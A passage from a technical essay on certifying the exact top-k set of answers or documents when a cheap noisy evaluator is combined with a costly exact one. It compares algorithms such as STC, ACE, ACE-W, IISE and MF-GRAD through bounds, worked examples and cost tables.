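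One objection to this construction is that it assumes a method uses only the intervals, although the cheap evaluator's averages carry more information. With twelve scores per answer and σ = .1, an error of .05 is 1.7 standard errors. The chance that all eight averages are off by at least that much, each in the required direction, is less than one in 100 billion. A method that took this into account could reasonably dismiss the case.

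The objection no longer holds if the values are closer together. If three answers are worth .701 and five are worth .699, the difference is less than a tenth of a standard error, and eight averages close to .70 are unsurprising. Twelve cheap scores then give any method almost no information about which answers are better, so nearly every answer needs a costly call. Many users would not care about a difference of .002, but guaranteeing the exact top-k set requires resolving it.

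In these cases, even someone who knew all the values would need to call on every answer to prove which three are best. Other cases are hard only because the user doesn't know where to look. In an example from Sui and Tang, each call reveals a candidate's loss in one scenario. The candidate has n unknown losses and beats a rival with a known score unless one of the losses is large. If one is, a single call on the right scenario proves that the candidate loses. A deterministic method checks the scenarios in a fixed order until it finds a loss, so the large loss may be in the last scenario it checks, which takes n calls. For a randomised method, Sui and Tang average over the scenarios that could contain the large loss. Whatever order the method chooses, the average position of that loss is (n + 1)/2, so for at least one scenario the expected number of calls is at least that high.

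There is a gap between Oettershagen's lower bound, m(ε_max), and the upper bound for STC, m(4ε_max), which the paper describes as an open question. The 4 multiplies the radius, so its effect on the number of calls depends on where the values lie. If they are evenly spread, the two bounds differ by a factor of four. In the search for the best of 1,000 items, m(.05) is 1 and m(.20) is 1,000. In that search, a user who must make all the calls at once needs 1,000, while one who can wait for each result may need only one.

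The lower bound is also a worst-case result, meaning that for some intervals, some true values consistent with them make the problem this hard. A different collection with the same near-tie mass can be much easier. In Oettershagen's simulations, the methods that choose costly calls one at a time used less than 3% of m(ε_max) on average. In the eight-answer example, costly calls on C and D would have been enough, because they would have returned values of .70 and .66, while A and B can't be below .74 and E can't be above .65.

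## How many calls are saved by choosing them one at a time?

STC chooses all of its costly calls before making any of them. Oettershagen's second algorithm, ACE ("adaptive certification of the exact top-k"), makes one call and updates the intervals before choosing the next call.

### How ACE chooses the next call

ACE starts from the same intervals as STC and repeats four steps.

1. Take the k items with the highest upper bounds as the provisional top k. These are the insiders for now, and all the other items are outsiders.
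2. Find the critical pair, which consists of the insider i with the lowest lower bound and the outsider j with the highest upper bound.
3. If L(i) ≥ U(j), stop and return the provisional top k.
4. Otherwise, make a costly call on whichever of the two has the wider interval, and replace that interval with the exact value.

In the eight-answer example with k = 3, ACE stops after two calls, whereas STC makes five.

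| Round | Provisional top 3 | Insider i | Outsider j | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | D, worth at least .61 | C, worth at most .76 | Call on D, which is worth .66 |
| 2 | A, B, C | C, worth at least .56 | D, worth exactly .66 | Call on C, which is worth .70 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, worth exactly .70 | D, worth exactly .66 | Stop |

In the first round both intervals are .20 wide, so ACE could just as well start with C. It would then make its next call on D and stop with the same answer.

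### Why the result is correct

Suppose that all the intervals contain their true values. When ACE stops, any insider x and any outsider y satisfy

v(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ L(i) ≥ U(j) ≥ U(y) ≥ v(y).

Every insider is therefore at least as good as every outsider. If the k-th and (k+1)-th best items are equally good, more than one set is correct, and ACE returns one of them.

ACE always stops, because it never calls on the same item twice. A repeat call could happen only if the values of both i and j were already known exactly. But i's upper bound is at least as high as j's, so v(i) would be at least v(j), and ACE would already have stopped.

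Oettershagen also states that ACE never calls on an item outside the initial ambiguous set. To see why, suppose ACE has not stopped, so L(i) < U(j).

- The insider i is not certainly in the top k, because L(i) is below U(j), which is at most Uₖ. It is not certainly out either, because its upper bound is one of the k highest.
- The outsider j is not certainly in, because its upper bound is at most Uₖ. If it were certainly out, U(j) would be below Lₖ, and k items would have lower bounds above U(j). Those k items would have to be the insiders, so L(i) would be above U(j) too, which is a contradiction.
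- Each call replaces an interval with a point inside it. Lₖ can therefore only rise and Uₖ can only fall, so an item that was settled at the start stays settled.

ACE therefore makes no more calls than STC. The same argument works for the improved version of STC, because its test uses the (k+1)-th highest upper bound, which is U(j). We can't work out how many calls ACE saves from this limit alone, so we need something to compare it with.

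### The fewest calls that could have been enough

The hindsight benchmark, usually written OPT, is the smallest number of costly calls that someone who already knew every true value would need to prove the answer to someone who had seen only the intervals. *Optimal Verification of a Minimum-Weight Basis in an Uncertainty Matroid* (Diwan, Hellerstein and Megow, 2025) defines a certificate as a set of calls sufficient for this proof and gives an efficient way to find the cheapest one for a broad class of problems. For a top-k set, the paper's condition is that, after the calls, the lower bound of every item in the set is at least as high as the upper bound of every item outside it.

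This condition reduces to a simple count. If it holds, some cutoff c separates the two groups, and c must lie between the value of the (k+1)-th best item and t*. An item in the true top k needs a call if its interval starts below c, and any other item needs a call if its interval ends above c. Therefore

OPT = the minimum over c of (top-k items with L(x) < c) + (other items with U(x) > c).

In the eight-answer example, c can be anywhere from .66 to .70. The interval for C starts below that range and the interval for D ends above it, so only these two answers need a call. OPT is therefore 2, and no method could have made fewer calls than ACE.

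In the earlier search for the best of 1,000 items, a cutoff of .85 lies inside the best item's interval and above every other item's interval, so OPT is 1.

The benchmark also shows when little can be saved. In the earlier collection of 10,000 items, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and intervals of radius .05, neighbouring values are only about .0001 apart, so c can hardly vary. About 1,000 intervals contain c, and each of those items needs a call. STC would call on the roughly 2,000 items within about .10 of the threshold, so no method can save more than about half of its calls.

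### Where the benchmark comes from

Kahan introduced this comparison in 1991, in the work on interval data that also produced the threshold band. According to *The update complexity of selection and related problems* (Gupta, Sabharwal and Sen, 2018), he compared his algorithms with a "lucky" one that always guesses the best calls to make. One of his tasks was to find every item that shares the k-th value. His rule, in the version that Erlebach and de Lima analyse, is to make each call on an item whose interval covers the whole band.

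This rule makes no unnecessary calls if the user also wants to know the threshold. The band contains t*, so if an item's interval covers the band, it also contains t*. Without a call on that item, nobody can tell whether its value equals t*. The lucky algorithm would therefore also have to make every call that the rule makes.

Certifying a top-k set can be easier than this. If the intervals of all the top-k items lie above all the other intervals, the set is certain without any calls, even though t* is still unknown. In the count above, Kahan's rule fixes c at t*, but a certificate for the set can use a lower cutoff. The rule therefore makes at most OPT + g calls, where g is the number of top-k items whose intervals start between the (k+1)-th value and t*. With 10,000 evenly spread values, this gap is so narrow that g is usually zero or close to it.

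Later researchers used a different standard, the number of calls in the worst case. *Computing the Median with Uncertainty* (Feder, Motwani and colleagues, 2003), which extended a 2000 conference paper, gave optimal algorithms for finding the k-th smallest value to within a chosen precision, both with calls chosen in advance and with calls chosen one at a time. According to a summary in *On Computing Functions with Uncertainty* (Khanna and Tan, 2001), choosing calls one at a time saves at most half of them by this standard when every call costs the same.

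This is consistent with the search among 1,000 items, where one call can replace 1,000 because the best item's value of .90 was favourable. If it had been worth .80, each of its 999 rivals could still have been worth up to .81, and every method would have needed to make a call on each of them. A worst-case standard and the lower bound in the previous section are both based only on that outcome.

Khanna and Tan instead compared the number of calls an algorithm makes with OPT, the fewest calls that could certify the answer for the same values. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of ρ if it never makes more than ρ·OPT calls. For finding an item of a given rank, they proved that the best possible ratio grows in proportion to the largest number of intervals that all overlap one another. That number is about 1,000 for the 10,000 evenly spread values, so the guarantee is useless there. However,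 their lower bound relies on values that fall exactly on the end of an interval, and much better guarantees are possible without such coincidences.

### One of the critical pair always needs a call

A witness set is a group of items that contains at least one item from every certificate. Gupta and colleagues describe the standard method, which is to find a witness set, call the costly evaluator on every item in it, and repeat until the answer is certain. If no witness set has more than two items, this takes at most 2·OPT calls, where OPT is the number of calls in the smallest certificate, because each witness set contains at least one item from that certificate.

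ACE's critical pair is a witness set, except when there are exact ties. Suppose L(i) < U(j), so ACE has not stopped, and suppose some certificate includes no calls on i or j. There are four possibilities for the set it certifies.

- **It contains i but not j.** The certificate then needs L(i) ≥ U(j), which is false.
- **It contains j but not i.** The certificate then needs L(j) ≥ U(i). But i is the insider, so U(i) ≥ U(j) ≥ L(j). All three would have to be equal.
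- **It contains both.** Some other insider x must then have lost its place, so the certificate has to show that x is worth no more than L(i). But the lower bound of x is at least L(i), so x would have to be worth exactly L(i).
- **It contains neither.** Some other outsider y must then have taken a place, so the certificate has to show that y is worth at least U(j). But the upper bound of y is at most U(j), so y would have to be worth exactly U(j).

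Every certificate therefore includes a call on i or j, unless a value coincides with the end of an interval. A user who calls on both items each time makes at most 2·OPT calls. If the user already knows the exact value of one item, the certificate must include a call on the other.

This agrees with the published results. Merino and Soto report that Erlebach, Hoffmann and Kammer proved a bound of 2·OPT for a class of problems that includes both top-k selection and finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points. They add that no deterministic method can guarantee a smaller factor.

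Suppose answer P has the interval [.40, .70], answer Q has the interval [.50, .80], and the user wants the better one. Whichever the user evaluates first, that call may turn out to be unnecessary. If the user starts with P and it is worth .60, Q could still be better or worse, so the user must evaluate Q too. If Q is then worth .75, a call on Q alone would have been enough, because P could not exceed .70. If the user instead starts with Q and it is worth .60, the user must evaluate P too. If P is then worth .45, a call on P alone would have been enough, because Q could not be below .50.

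Gupta and colleagues give an example that seems to contradict the bound of 2·OPT, because any method can be forced to make k calls where one would have been enough. Adapted to the best items instead of the smallest, the example has k items that could be worth anything between 0 and 1, and k more that are known to be worth .40. Of the uncertain items, k − 1 are worth .80 and one is worth .20. A single call on the item worth .20 proves that the k-th best value is .40, but in the worst case a method calls that item last.

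The example is about finding the k-th best item, which is a different task from finding the top-k set. To certify the set, even someone who knew the values would have to call the costly evaluator on all k uncertain items, since each could otherwise be on either side of .40. OPT for the set is therefore k, so the method made no unnecessary calls.

Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit of OPT + min(k, n − k) calls for the k-th item. The same limit holds for the set. Kahan's rule makes at most OPT + k calls, because g cannot exceed k, and its mirror image, which targets the (k+1)-th value, makes at most OPT + (n − k). This limit is much lower than 2·OPT when k is small and near-ties are common. If k is 10 and OPT is 500, the limit is 510 calls instead of 1,000.

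### ACE can make far more calls than necessary

ACE makes each call only on the member of the critical pair with the wider interval. A call chosen this way doesn't always help close the distance between i and j, although Oettershagen argues that it does. ACE also has no guarantee of the form 2·OPT.

Suppose there are k insiders, each with the interval [.40, .90] and a true value of .80, and one rival with the interval [.30, .50] and a true value of .35. The critical pair is the rival and any one of the insiders. The insider's interval is wider, so ACE calls the costly evaluator on the insider and learns that its value is .80. The next insider still has a lower bound of .40, so the distance between L(i) and U(j) is unchanged, and ACE ends up calling on all k insiders. A single call on the rival would have lowered its upper bound to .35, below every insider's lower bound. With k = 100, ACE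 makes 100 calls when one would have been enough, and calling on both members of the pair would have taken two.

Kahan's rule also makes k calls in this case, because every insider's interval starts in the wide gap between .35 and .80. But ACE can make many unnecessary calls even when k = 1, where Kahan's rule makes at most one call more than OPT. Suppose the best of 1,000 items has the interval [.50, .70] and is worth .65, while the other 999 each have the interval [.10, .60] and are worth .20. Those 999 intervals are wider, so ACE calls on all 999 items. Kahan's rule starts with the best item, because only its interval covers the band, and that one call is enough.

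These examples use intervals of different widths, which can happen if the cheap evaluator is more erratic on some items than on others. Equal widths don't solve the problem, because ACE must then break ties between insiders and outsiders. If ties go to insiders, ACE makes k calls when k insiders worth .52 each have the interval [.42, .62] and the rival is again worth .35 with the interval [.30, .50]. This can happen without unusual errors, given a group of similar items at the top, a gap below them and one slightly overrated rival. If ties go to outsiders, ACE may call the costly evaluator on all 999 rivals in the earlier search for the best of 1,000 items.

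To restore the guarantee, the user can call on the wider item, check whether the set is certain and, if it isn't, call on the other member of the same pair before looking for a new pair. In the eight-answer example this still takes two calls. The user can instead toss a coin to choose which member of the pair to call on. Each call then has at least an even chance of being in the smallest certificate, so the expected number of calls is at most 2·OPT. Merino and Soto report that Megow, Meißner and Skutella used randomness more cleverly to lower the factor to about 1.71 for minimum spanning trees, the network problem mentioned above.

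All these limits are on the number of calls, not their cost. If one member of the pair is a two-line answer and the other is a 300-page contract, evaluating both could cost far more than twice the minimum.

### When values fall exactly on the end of an interval

The tie condition matters mainly for scores of 0 and 1. Other detailed expert scores will rarely equal the end of an interval, but an interval on a scale from 0 to 1 often ends at 1, as A's does in the example, and experts do give full marks.

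Khanna and Tan show how much this can matter with n items that could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. Their user wants the lowest value, and the only item worth 0 is the last one checked. A similar example with the highest value is a search for the one correct answer among n, with an expert who marks answers right or wrong. A lucky user has the expert check the correct answer first and can stop immediately, because nothing can score above 1. A user with no information about which answer is correct needs about n/2 calls on average.

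Diwan and colleagues show that, for their class of problems, the best competitive ratio is 2 when values can't fall on the ends of intervals and n when they can. But the ratio is 2 again if the algorithm is told which set to certify and that set is one of those that need the fewest calls to certify. The extra calls are therefore spent on finding the right set, not on proving that it is right. So when an expert marks answers right or wrong, it makes sense to start with the answers that the cheap evaluator scored highest. Neither ACE nor the rule of calling the costly evaluator on both members of a pair is designed to do this.

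### Several reviewers at once

ACE leaves most of a review panel idle, because each call depends on the result of the one before. If a review takes a day, 200 calls one after another take 200 days. Erlebach and de Lima study the case in which up to b calls can run in parallel each round, and count rounds instead of calls. Someone who knew the values could finish in OPT/b rounds, rounded up, since the calls in a certificate can be made in any order.

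A method that evaluates only critical pairs needs the results for one pair before it can choose the next, so with ten reviewers, two would be busy and eight would wait. Such a method can take b times as many rounds as necessary.

Erlebach and de Lima solve this for Kahan's task of finding the threshold and every item that shares it. They fill each round in a fixed order of priority:

1. items whose intervals cover the whole threshold band;
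2. items whose intervals lie strictly inside the band;
3. items whose intervals overlap only the bottom or only the top of the band, taken alternately from the two ends, with the largest overlap first.

All the calls in the first group are necessary, and the second group is always smaller than the first. In the third group, the items whose intervals contain t* come first at each end. If the method needs another round, at least one end still has such an item unevaluated, so all the calls made so far at that end were necessary. Because the calls alternate between ends, the other end has received about the same number. So at most half of the calls in any round before the last are unnecessary, and the method needs at most twice as many rounds as someone who knew the values.

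With two reviewers and the eight answers, the first call evaluates D, whose interval covers the band. The second evaluates C, which has the largest overlap with the bottom of the band. The certificate with the fewest calls consists of these two, so one round is enough.

Some waste is unavoidable. In another of their examples, a single item has the interval [.20, .60], several have the interval [0, .30], and equally many have the interval [.50, .80]. The task is to find the middle value and every item that shares it. If the single item is worth .25, any calls on the upper group were wasted, and if it is worth .55, any calls on the lower group were. The reviewers have to choose a group before they know which case holds, so they may need a second round where one would have been enough. The example leaves open whether a better method could always finish with one extra round.

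When k is small, the user can certify the set more simply by sending items to the reviewers in order of upper bound, highest first, b at a time, until the set is certain. If c is the cutoff in the smallest certificate, which uses OPT reads, then no unread item can belong in the top k once the reviewers have read every item whose upper bound is above c. By then they have read at most k top items, plus other items that are also in the smallest certificate, so the number of rounds is at most (OPT + k)/b, rounded up. Erlebach and de Lima prove almost the same limit for finding the value of the threshold. With ten reviewers, k = 10 and OPT = 200, the user needs at most 21 rounds, while someone who already knew the values would need 20.

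The cheap averages can also help to choose the calls in the first round. Diwan and colleagues describe a method for users who have predictions of the true values. It makes all the calls that would form the cheapest certificate if the predictions were right, and then calls on everything else if the answer is still uncertain. In the eight-answer example, the averages predict a top three of A, B and D, with D at .71 and C at .66. The cheapest certificate for that prediction is a call on C and a call on D. Their real values prove that the top three is A, B and C, so the method finds the right set in one round although the prediction was wrong. If the answer is still uncertain after the first round, a user can update the intervals and plan another round instead of calling on everything else.

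Some teams can send their reviewers any number of items at once, but only in a few batches. Meißner studied this case in a 2018 thesis. Erlebach and de Lima report that with r batches, the best possible guarantee for finding the lowest or highest of n values is OPT times a factor of n^(1/r), rounded up to a whole number. For 1,000 items, the factor is 1,000 with one batch, 32 with two, 10 with three and 2 with ten.

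The three-batch figure comes from using larger and larger batches. The user sorts the items by upper bound and makes calls for the first 10, then continues to 100 if necessary, and then to all 1,000. The smallest certificate for the best item and its value always consists of the items at the top of this list. If the first 10 calls don't settle the question, OPT must be more than 10, so 100 calls are less than ten times OPT. The same reasoning applies to the last batch.

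## How should cheap calls be spent when they have a price?

STC and ACE both start by collecting the same number of cheap scores for every item, which wastes many of them. In the eight-answer example, a few scores are enough to show that H is not in the top three, but even twelve are not enough to settle whether C and D are. Oettershagen's third algorithm, ACE-W, moves cheap calls from items like H to items like C and D.

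### More cheap calls for the items in doubt

The user sets a total budget of cheap calls, along with a minimum and a maximum number per item. ACE-W then takes four steps.

1. Make the minimum number of cheap calls on every item.
2. Make the next cheap call on the ambiguous item with the widest interval, skipping any item that has reached the maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 until the budget runs out or no item is ambiguous.
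4. Freeze the intervals and run ACE.

The simulations with 10,000 items had a budget of 120,000 cheap calls, or twelve per item. Each item received at least six, which left half the budget for the items that needed more. If 2,000 items were ambiguous after the first six scores, each could get 30 more, for a total of 36. Its interval would then be 42% narrower than with the twelve scores it would get from an even split.

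The user looks at the data after every call, so ACE-W needs anytime-valid intervals, which Oettershagen uses. The paper also states that intervals only shrink during this phase, so a settled item never becomes ambiguous again. This is guaranteed only if the user keeps the overlap of each item's successive intervals, because each new score moves the average and can raise the estimate of the noise. Suppose a few unusually low scores moved D's interval from [.61, .81] to [.57, .75]. The third-highest lower bound would fall from .61 to .57, and F, whose interval ends at .57, would become ambiguous again. If the user kept only the overlap, D's interval would be [.61, .75], and F would stay out.

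The early stop in step 3 also needs a correction. The ambiguous set is never empty under Oettershagen's definition, so ACE-W would keep making cheap calls after the top k was certain. With the sharper test for items at the top, the set becomes empty as soon as the intervals determine the top k.

If all items are equally noisy, the ambiguous item with the fewest scores has the widest interval, so ACE-W takes the ambiguous items in turn, regardless of how close each is to the boundary. In the eight-answer example, the sharper test leaves B, C, D and E ambiguous. Suppose each gets 24 more cheap scores and the averages stay the same. The radius falls to about .06, which settles B and E but not C and D. ACE then makes costly calls on C and D, just as it would have without the 96 extra scores.

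ACE-W did roughly halve ACE's costly calls in the simulations, so such waste is not typical. But ACE-W takes its budget of cheap calls as given. To choose that budget, the user has to know what it costs to settle an item with cheap calls alone.

### Near-ties take most of the calls

ACE's critical pair comes from LUCB (for "lower and upper confidence bounds"), an algorithm that uses only one noisy evaluator. *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012) introduced LUCB for the bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. Each item is a machine with an unknown average payout, and each score is one play.

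LUCB scores every item once and takes the k items with the highest averages as the provisional top k. It then rescores the critical pair, which is the item inside this set with the lowest lower bound and the item outside it with the highest upper bound. It updates the averages and intervals, picks the provisional top k again, and repeats until the outside item's upper bound exceeds the inside item's lower bound by less than a tolerance α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every returned item then has a true value of at least t* − α, where t* is the k-th highest true value. If α is smaller than the gap between the k-th item and the next, this guarantee means the returned set is exactly the top k.

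The expected number of calls grows in proportion to H·ln(H/δ), where

H = the sum over all items of 1 / max(gap, α/2)².

An item's gap is its lead over the (k+1)-th best item if it is in the top k, and otherwise how far it falls short of the k-th best. When α is just under .04 in the eight-answer example, C and D both have gaps of .04, and each contributes 625 to H. The other six answers together contribute 154, so the near-tie between C and D accounts for 89% of H. If C's lead over D were half as large, these two terms would be four times as large. If C and D were equal and α were zero, LUCB would probably never stop.

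An exact costly evaluator puts a limit on this. However close C and D are, one costly call on each ends the matter.

### When is a costly call the better buy?

Let c_cheap and c_costly be the prices of a cheap call and a costly call. The boundary of the top k lies halfway between the k-th best value and the next. Let Δ be an item's distance from this boundary, which in a large collection is practically the same as its distance from t*.

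With independent errors, the ambiguous items are roughly those within 2ε of the boundary, so settling an item takes a radius of about Δ/2. Putting this into the Gaussian formula for the radius gives the number of cheap calls:

N ≈ 8σ² · ln(2n/δ) / Δ².

These calls cost N · c_cheap. They cost as much as one costly call when Δ equals the break-even gap,

Δ* = σ · √( 8 · c_cheap · ln(2n/δ) / c_costly ).

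For items closer to the boundary than Δ*, one costly call costs less than the cheap calls the item would need. With σ = .1, n = 10,000, δ = .05 and a costly call priced at 1,000 times a cheap one, Δ* is about .03. For the eight answers at the same price ratio, it is .021. C and D are each .02 from the boundary, so each would need about 1,150 cheap scores, which cost slightly more than one costly call. E, the next closest answer at .10, needs only 47 cheap scores.

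The break-even gap shrinks with the square root of the price ratio, so making the judge 100 times cheaper narrows the gap only by a factor of ten. At the translation prices quoted earlier, an expert's grade costs about 575 times as much as a judge's, and the gap for 10,000 items is .042. At the prices in the study by Ao and colleagues, where the ratio is 20, the gap would be .23 even if one audit revealed an item's exact value, so cheap calls would be worth their price only for items far from the boundary. The gap is also proportional to σ, so with a judge three times as noisy it would be almost .10 at a ratio of 1,000.

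Without knowing Δ in advance, the user can keep making cheap calls on an ambiguous item until they have cost as much as one costly call, then make the costly call. If the cheap calls settle the item before that point, the user has spent no more than necessary. Otherwise, the user has spent twice the price of a costly call. This rule therefore never costs more than double the cheaper of the two options. It also makes the price ratio a natural value for ACE-W's maximum number of cheap calls per item.

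The table compares four plans for 10,000 items with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a boundary at .5, σ = .1 and a price ratio of 1,000. It assumes that every item the cheap calls leave in doubt gets a costly call, although ACE would often need fewer.

| Plan | Cheap calls | Costly calls | Total cost, in costly calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly calls only | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The same number of cheap calls for every item (101, the best choice) | 1,010,000 | 2,020 | 3,030 |
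| Cheap calls until the item is settled or has had 1,000 | 1,240,000 | 640 | 1,880 |
| The cheaper option for each item, with every Δ known | 600,000 | 640 | 1,240 |

Stopping at a different time for each item costs over a third less than the best uniform plan. Anytime-valid intervals reduce the saving a little. If they were 15% wider, the third plan's total would be about 2,160.

In all three plans that use both evaluators, the total cost of the cheap calls is similar to that of the costly calls. A team that spends far more on one kind of call should check whether that balance is right. In Oettershagen's data-valuation experiment, ACE-W had 6,400 rounds of cheap sampling to share among 100 documents, while a single costly call took 8,192 rounds. Doubling the cheap budget would have reduced the total number of rounds if it had saved just one costly call.

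Oettershagen argues that expert time has no meaningful price. Even so, a team with a fixed number of expert hours can use the calculation by raising the price ratio until the predicted number of costly calls fits within those hours. For a limit of 200 costly calls in the collection above, the ratio is about 10,000.

### When the cheap evaluator has a known error

These calculations assume that the cheap evaluator is right on average and that the costly one is exact. Research on multi-fidelity bandits, where "fidelity" means an evaluator's accuracy, drops both assumptions. Every evaluator is noisy and has a price, and an item's average cheap score may differ from its true value by up to a known limit ξ. The aim is to find the single best item with probability at least 1 − δ at the lowest total cost. The cheap evaluator might be a coarse physics simulation or a test of a model's accuracy after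 a short training run.

Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, gave the first lower bound on this cost. In the worst case, the cheap evaluator underrates the best item by ξ and overrates its rivals by ξ, so a rival that is really Δ behind seems to be only Δ − 2ξ behind. The cost of ruling it out is then at least proportional to the smaller of

c_cheap · σ² / (Δ − 2ξ)²  and  c_costly · σ² / Δ²,

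and the bound adds these up over all the rivals. If Δ is 2ξ or less, only the costly evaluator can help. With ξ = .02, for example, no number of cheap scores could rule out a rival .04 behind in this worst case.

Their algorithm, IISE, begins with the cheapest evaluator. It scores all the remaining items equally often, adds ξ to the radius of each interval, and drops any item whose interval lies entirely below another's. It moves to a more accurate evaluator when the items it can still expect to drop would be cheaper to rule out that way. With two evaluators, this happens for rivals that are less than

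4ξ · √c_costly / ( √c_costly − √c_cheap )

behind the best. With ξ = .02, this is .083 at a price ratio of 1,000 and .103 at a ratio of 20. Most of this break-even gap comes from the cheap evaluator's possible error, which averaging can't reduce.

Poiani and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, IISE never costs more than ignoring the cheap evaluators. The proof needs an assumption about how prices and errors change from one evaluator to the next, which always holds when there are only two. IISE's upper bound has 4ξ where the lower bound has 2ξ, which left some room for improvement.

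In their experiments, total cost depended heavily on when the method switched evaluators. One task was to choose the first move in the dice game Yahtzee, where a cheap evaluation looks fewer moves ahead. IISE cost 0.5% as much as a standard method that used only the most accurate evaluator. A variant that stayed with each cheap evaluator for as long as possible cost 3.4 times as much as the standard method. In a simulation with 1,000 items and five evaluators, IISE cost 27% as much as the standard method, and the variant cost 33 times as much as the standard method.

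Poiani and colleagues also point out that an error shared by all items does no harm. A judge that overrates every answer by .20 still puts them in the right order. Only differences in error between items matter. When the algorithm was given a limit on these differences, the cost in the simulation with 1,000 items fell from 27% to 6%.

### Choosing an evaluator for each item

IISE uses the same evaluator for all remaining items at any one time. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead adapts LUCB to first find the critical pair and then pick an evaluator for each member. Ruling out an item takes a number of calls proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is what remains after allowing for the evaluator's possible error. The total price is therefore proportional to the price per call divided by gap², and the best evaluator is the one with the highest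 ratio of gap to √(price per call). If a costly call is priced at 20 times a cheap one, the cheap evaluator is the better choice when its remaining gap is at least about 22% (1/√20) of the true gap.

The gaps are unknown, so the algorithm must estimate them while it searches. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One keeps looking for the best evaluator for each item. The other tries all evaluators equally often until it finds one whose ratio is at least half the best, then stays with it. Trying both evaluators equally often is expensive when their prices are far apart. At a price ratio of 1,000, the cost guarantee for this version includes a factor of 1,001. Both versions also need an upper bound on the best item's value and a lower bound on the second-best's. For a search among image classifiers, Wang and colleagues suggest perfect accuracy as the upper bound and the published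 score of a common model as the lower bound.

Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024) found in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* that this algorithm can fail to stop. In one of their examples, the best item is worth .60 and its rival .50. The cheap evaluator's averages are .65 and .45, which exaggerate the difference, and ξ is .10. Even with unlimited cheap calls, a user who knows only ξ can conclude no more than that the best item is worth at least .55 and the rival at most .55, so the two intervals still touch.

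The selection rule nevertheless picks the cheap evaluator for both items if its price is low enough. The rule compares the rival's cheap scores with the best item's true value of .60, which the user doesn't know, so the gap appears to be a comfortable .05. It makes the same mistake in reverse for the best item. In a test on a similar pair, ordinary LUCB with only the costly evaluator stopped after about 100,000 calls. No run of the first version of Wang and colleagues' algorithm had stopped after 100 million calls, and 70% of the runs of the second version hadn't either. Poiani and colleagues traced the problem to an omission in the proof, which limits the number of calls on inferior items but not on the best one.

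Wang and colleagues' 2022 lower bound also treats each item separately, so it can be too low by a factor as large as the price ratio. The 2024 bound corrects this by treating the problem as a game. The user divides the money among all item-evaluator pairs. Then, from the sets of values that are consistent with ξ and have a different best item, an opponent picks the one that is hardest to tell apart from the true set. The minimum cost depends on how well the user's best division can distinguish these two sets.

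It can be best to use different evaluators for different items. In another example, one item is worth .60 and four are worth .50, the cheap evaluator underrates all five by .10, and ξ is .10. A costly call costs ten times as much as a cheap one. It is best to spend 62% of the money on costly calls for the best item and 38% on cheap calls for its four rivals. A rival's cheap scores average .40, so its value can't exceed .50, which is as low a limit as the costly evaluator could give. The best item's cheap scores average .50, so they show only that it is worth at least .40, which is too low to place it above its rivals.

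The paper's algorithm, MF-GRAD, repeatedly shifts its spending towards the calls that would best separate the leading item from its closest competitor. Only the prices and ξ must be known in advance, and the algorithm's cost matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. Little can be concluded from the proof about a moderate δ such as .05, but in experiments with δ = .01, MF-GRAD cost less than both IISE and a similar algorithm that used only the costly evaluator.

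The original paper also stated that the best plan almost always uses a single evaluator for each item. A later correction limits this result to two items. Poiani and colleagues suspect that finding the right evaluator for each item may be harder than finding the best item.

### From the best item to the top k

These three papers prove their results only for the single best item, but some of the ideas extend easily to a top-k set. LUCB already works for any k, and its stopping rule remains valid if the user adds ξ to the radius of the cheap intervals. With an exact costly evaluator, the same change raises the break-even gap from Δ* to about Δ* + 2ξ. For 10,000 items at a price ratio of 1,000, an error limit of ξ = .02 would raise this gap from .03 to .07. If the items were evenly spread, more than twice as many would then need a costly call.

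The way money was split in the five-item example also suggests a plan for small k. Costly calls fix the values of the leading items, and cheap calls can then rule out the many rivals. The earlier search for the best of 1,000 items worked this way, and one costly call on the best item was enough.

Extending MF-GRAD to top-k sets would be harder. When the goal is to find the best item, the opponent in the game has to lift one of n − 1 rivals above it. For a top-k set, the opponent can swap any member with any outsider, which gives k(n − k) options. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, the opponent has 990,000 options instead of 9,999. MF-GRAD's computing time per call already grows with the square of the number of items, so it is better suited to comparing a few AI systems than to screening an archive.

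The cost bounds in all three papers also assume that the costly evaluator is noisy. If one costly call settles each answer or document, the bounds can greatly overstate the cost of near-ties.

*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the cheap evaluator's error stays the same. It studies a cheap evaluator that becomes more accurate with use, such as a judge that a team keeps calibrating. Switching to the costly evaluator as soon as random error is small can then be premature, because the possible bias may still be falling. The paper's algorithm, TACC, makes further cheap calls on an item if their predicted reduction in the bias limit is large enough. The total price of these extra calls may not exceed that of one costly call, the same limit as in the rule for unbiased scores above.

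TACC requires knowing in advance how fast the error limit will fall, and asking an unchanged judge the same question again does not make it more accurate. The model also assumes that calls on one item improve only that item's scores, whereas calibrating a judge would normally affect its scores for every item. TACC is also designed to limit spending on calls to inferior items, not to certify which item is best.

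## What savings have been measured?

Oettershagen measured the savings in two experiments, a simulation and a search for valuable training documents. In both, ACE and ACE-W needed far fewer calls to the costly evaluator than STC. Neither experiment involved an LLM judge or a human expert, and both were designed so that the cheap evaluator's scores were right on average.

### A simulation with a clear gap

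The simulated collections ranged from 10,000 to about 300,000 items, and the task was to find the best 100. A gap of .05 around the threshold separated these from the rest. Up to 200 items lay close to the gap, and the others were well below it. Each item received 12 scores from the cheap evaluator, with Gaussian noise (σ = .1). The exception was ACE-W, which gave each item six scores and then distributed the other half of the total selectively.

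The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The last two columns include the cheap calls, counting 1,000 of them as one costly call.

| Method | Costly calls, 10,000 items | Costly calls, 300,000 items | Total cost, 10,000 items | Total cost, 300,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly calls on everything | 10,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| STC | 1,800 | 53,000 | 1,920 | 56,600 |
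| ACE | 200 | 800 | 320 | 4,400 |
| ACE-W | 100 | 100 | 220 | 3,700 |

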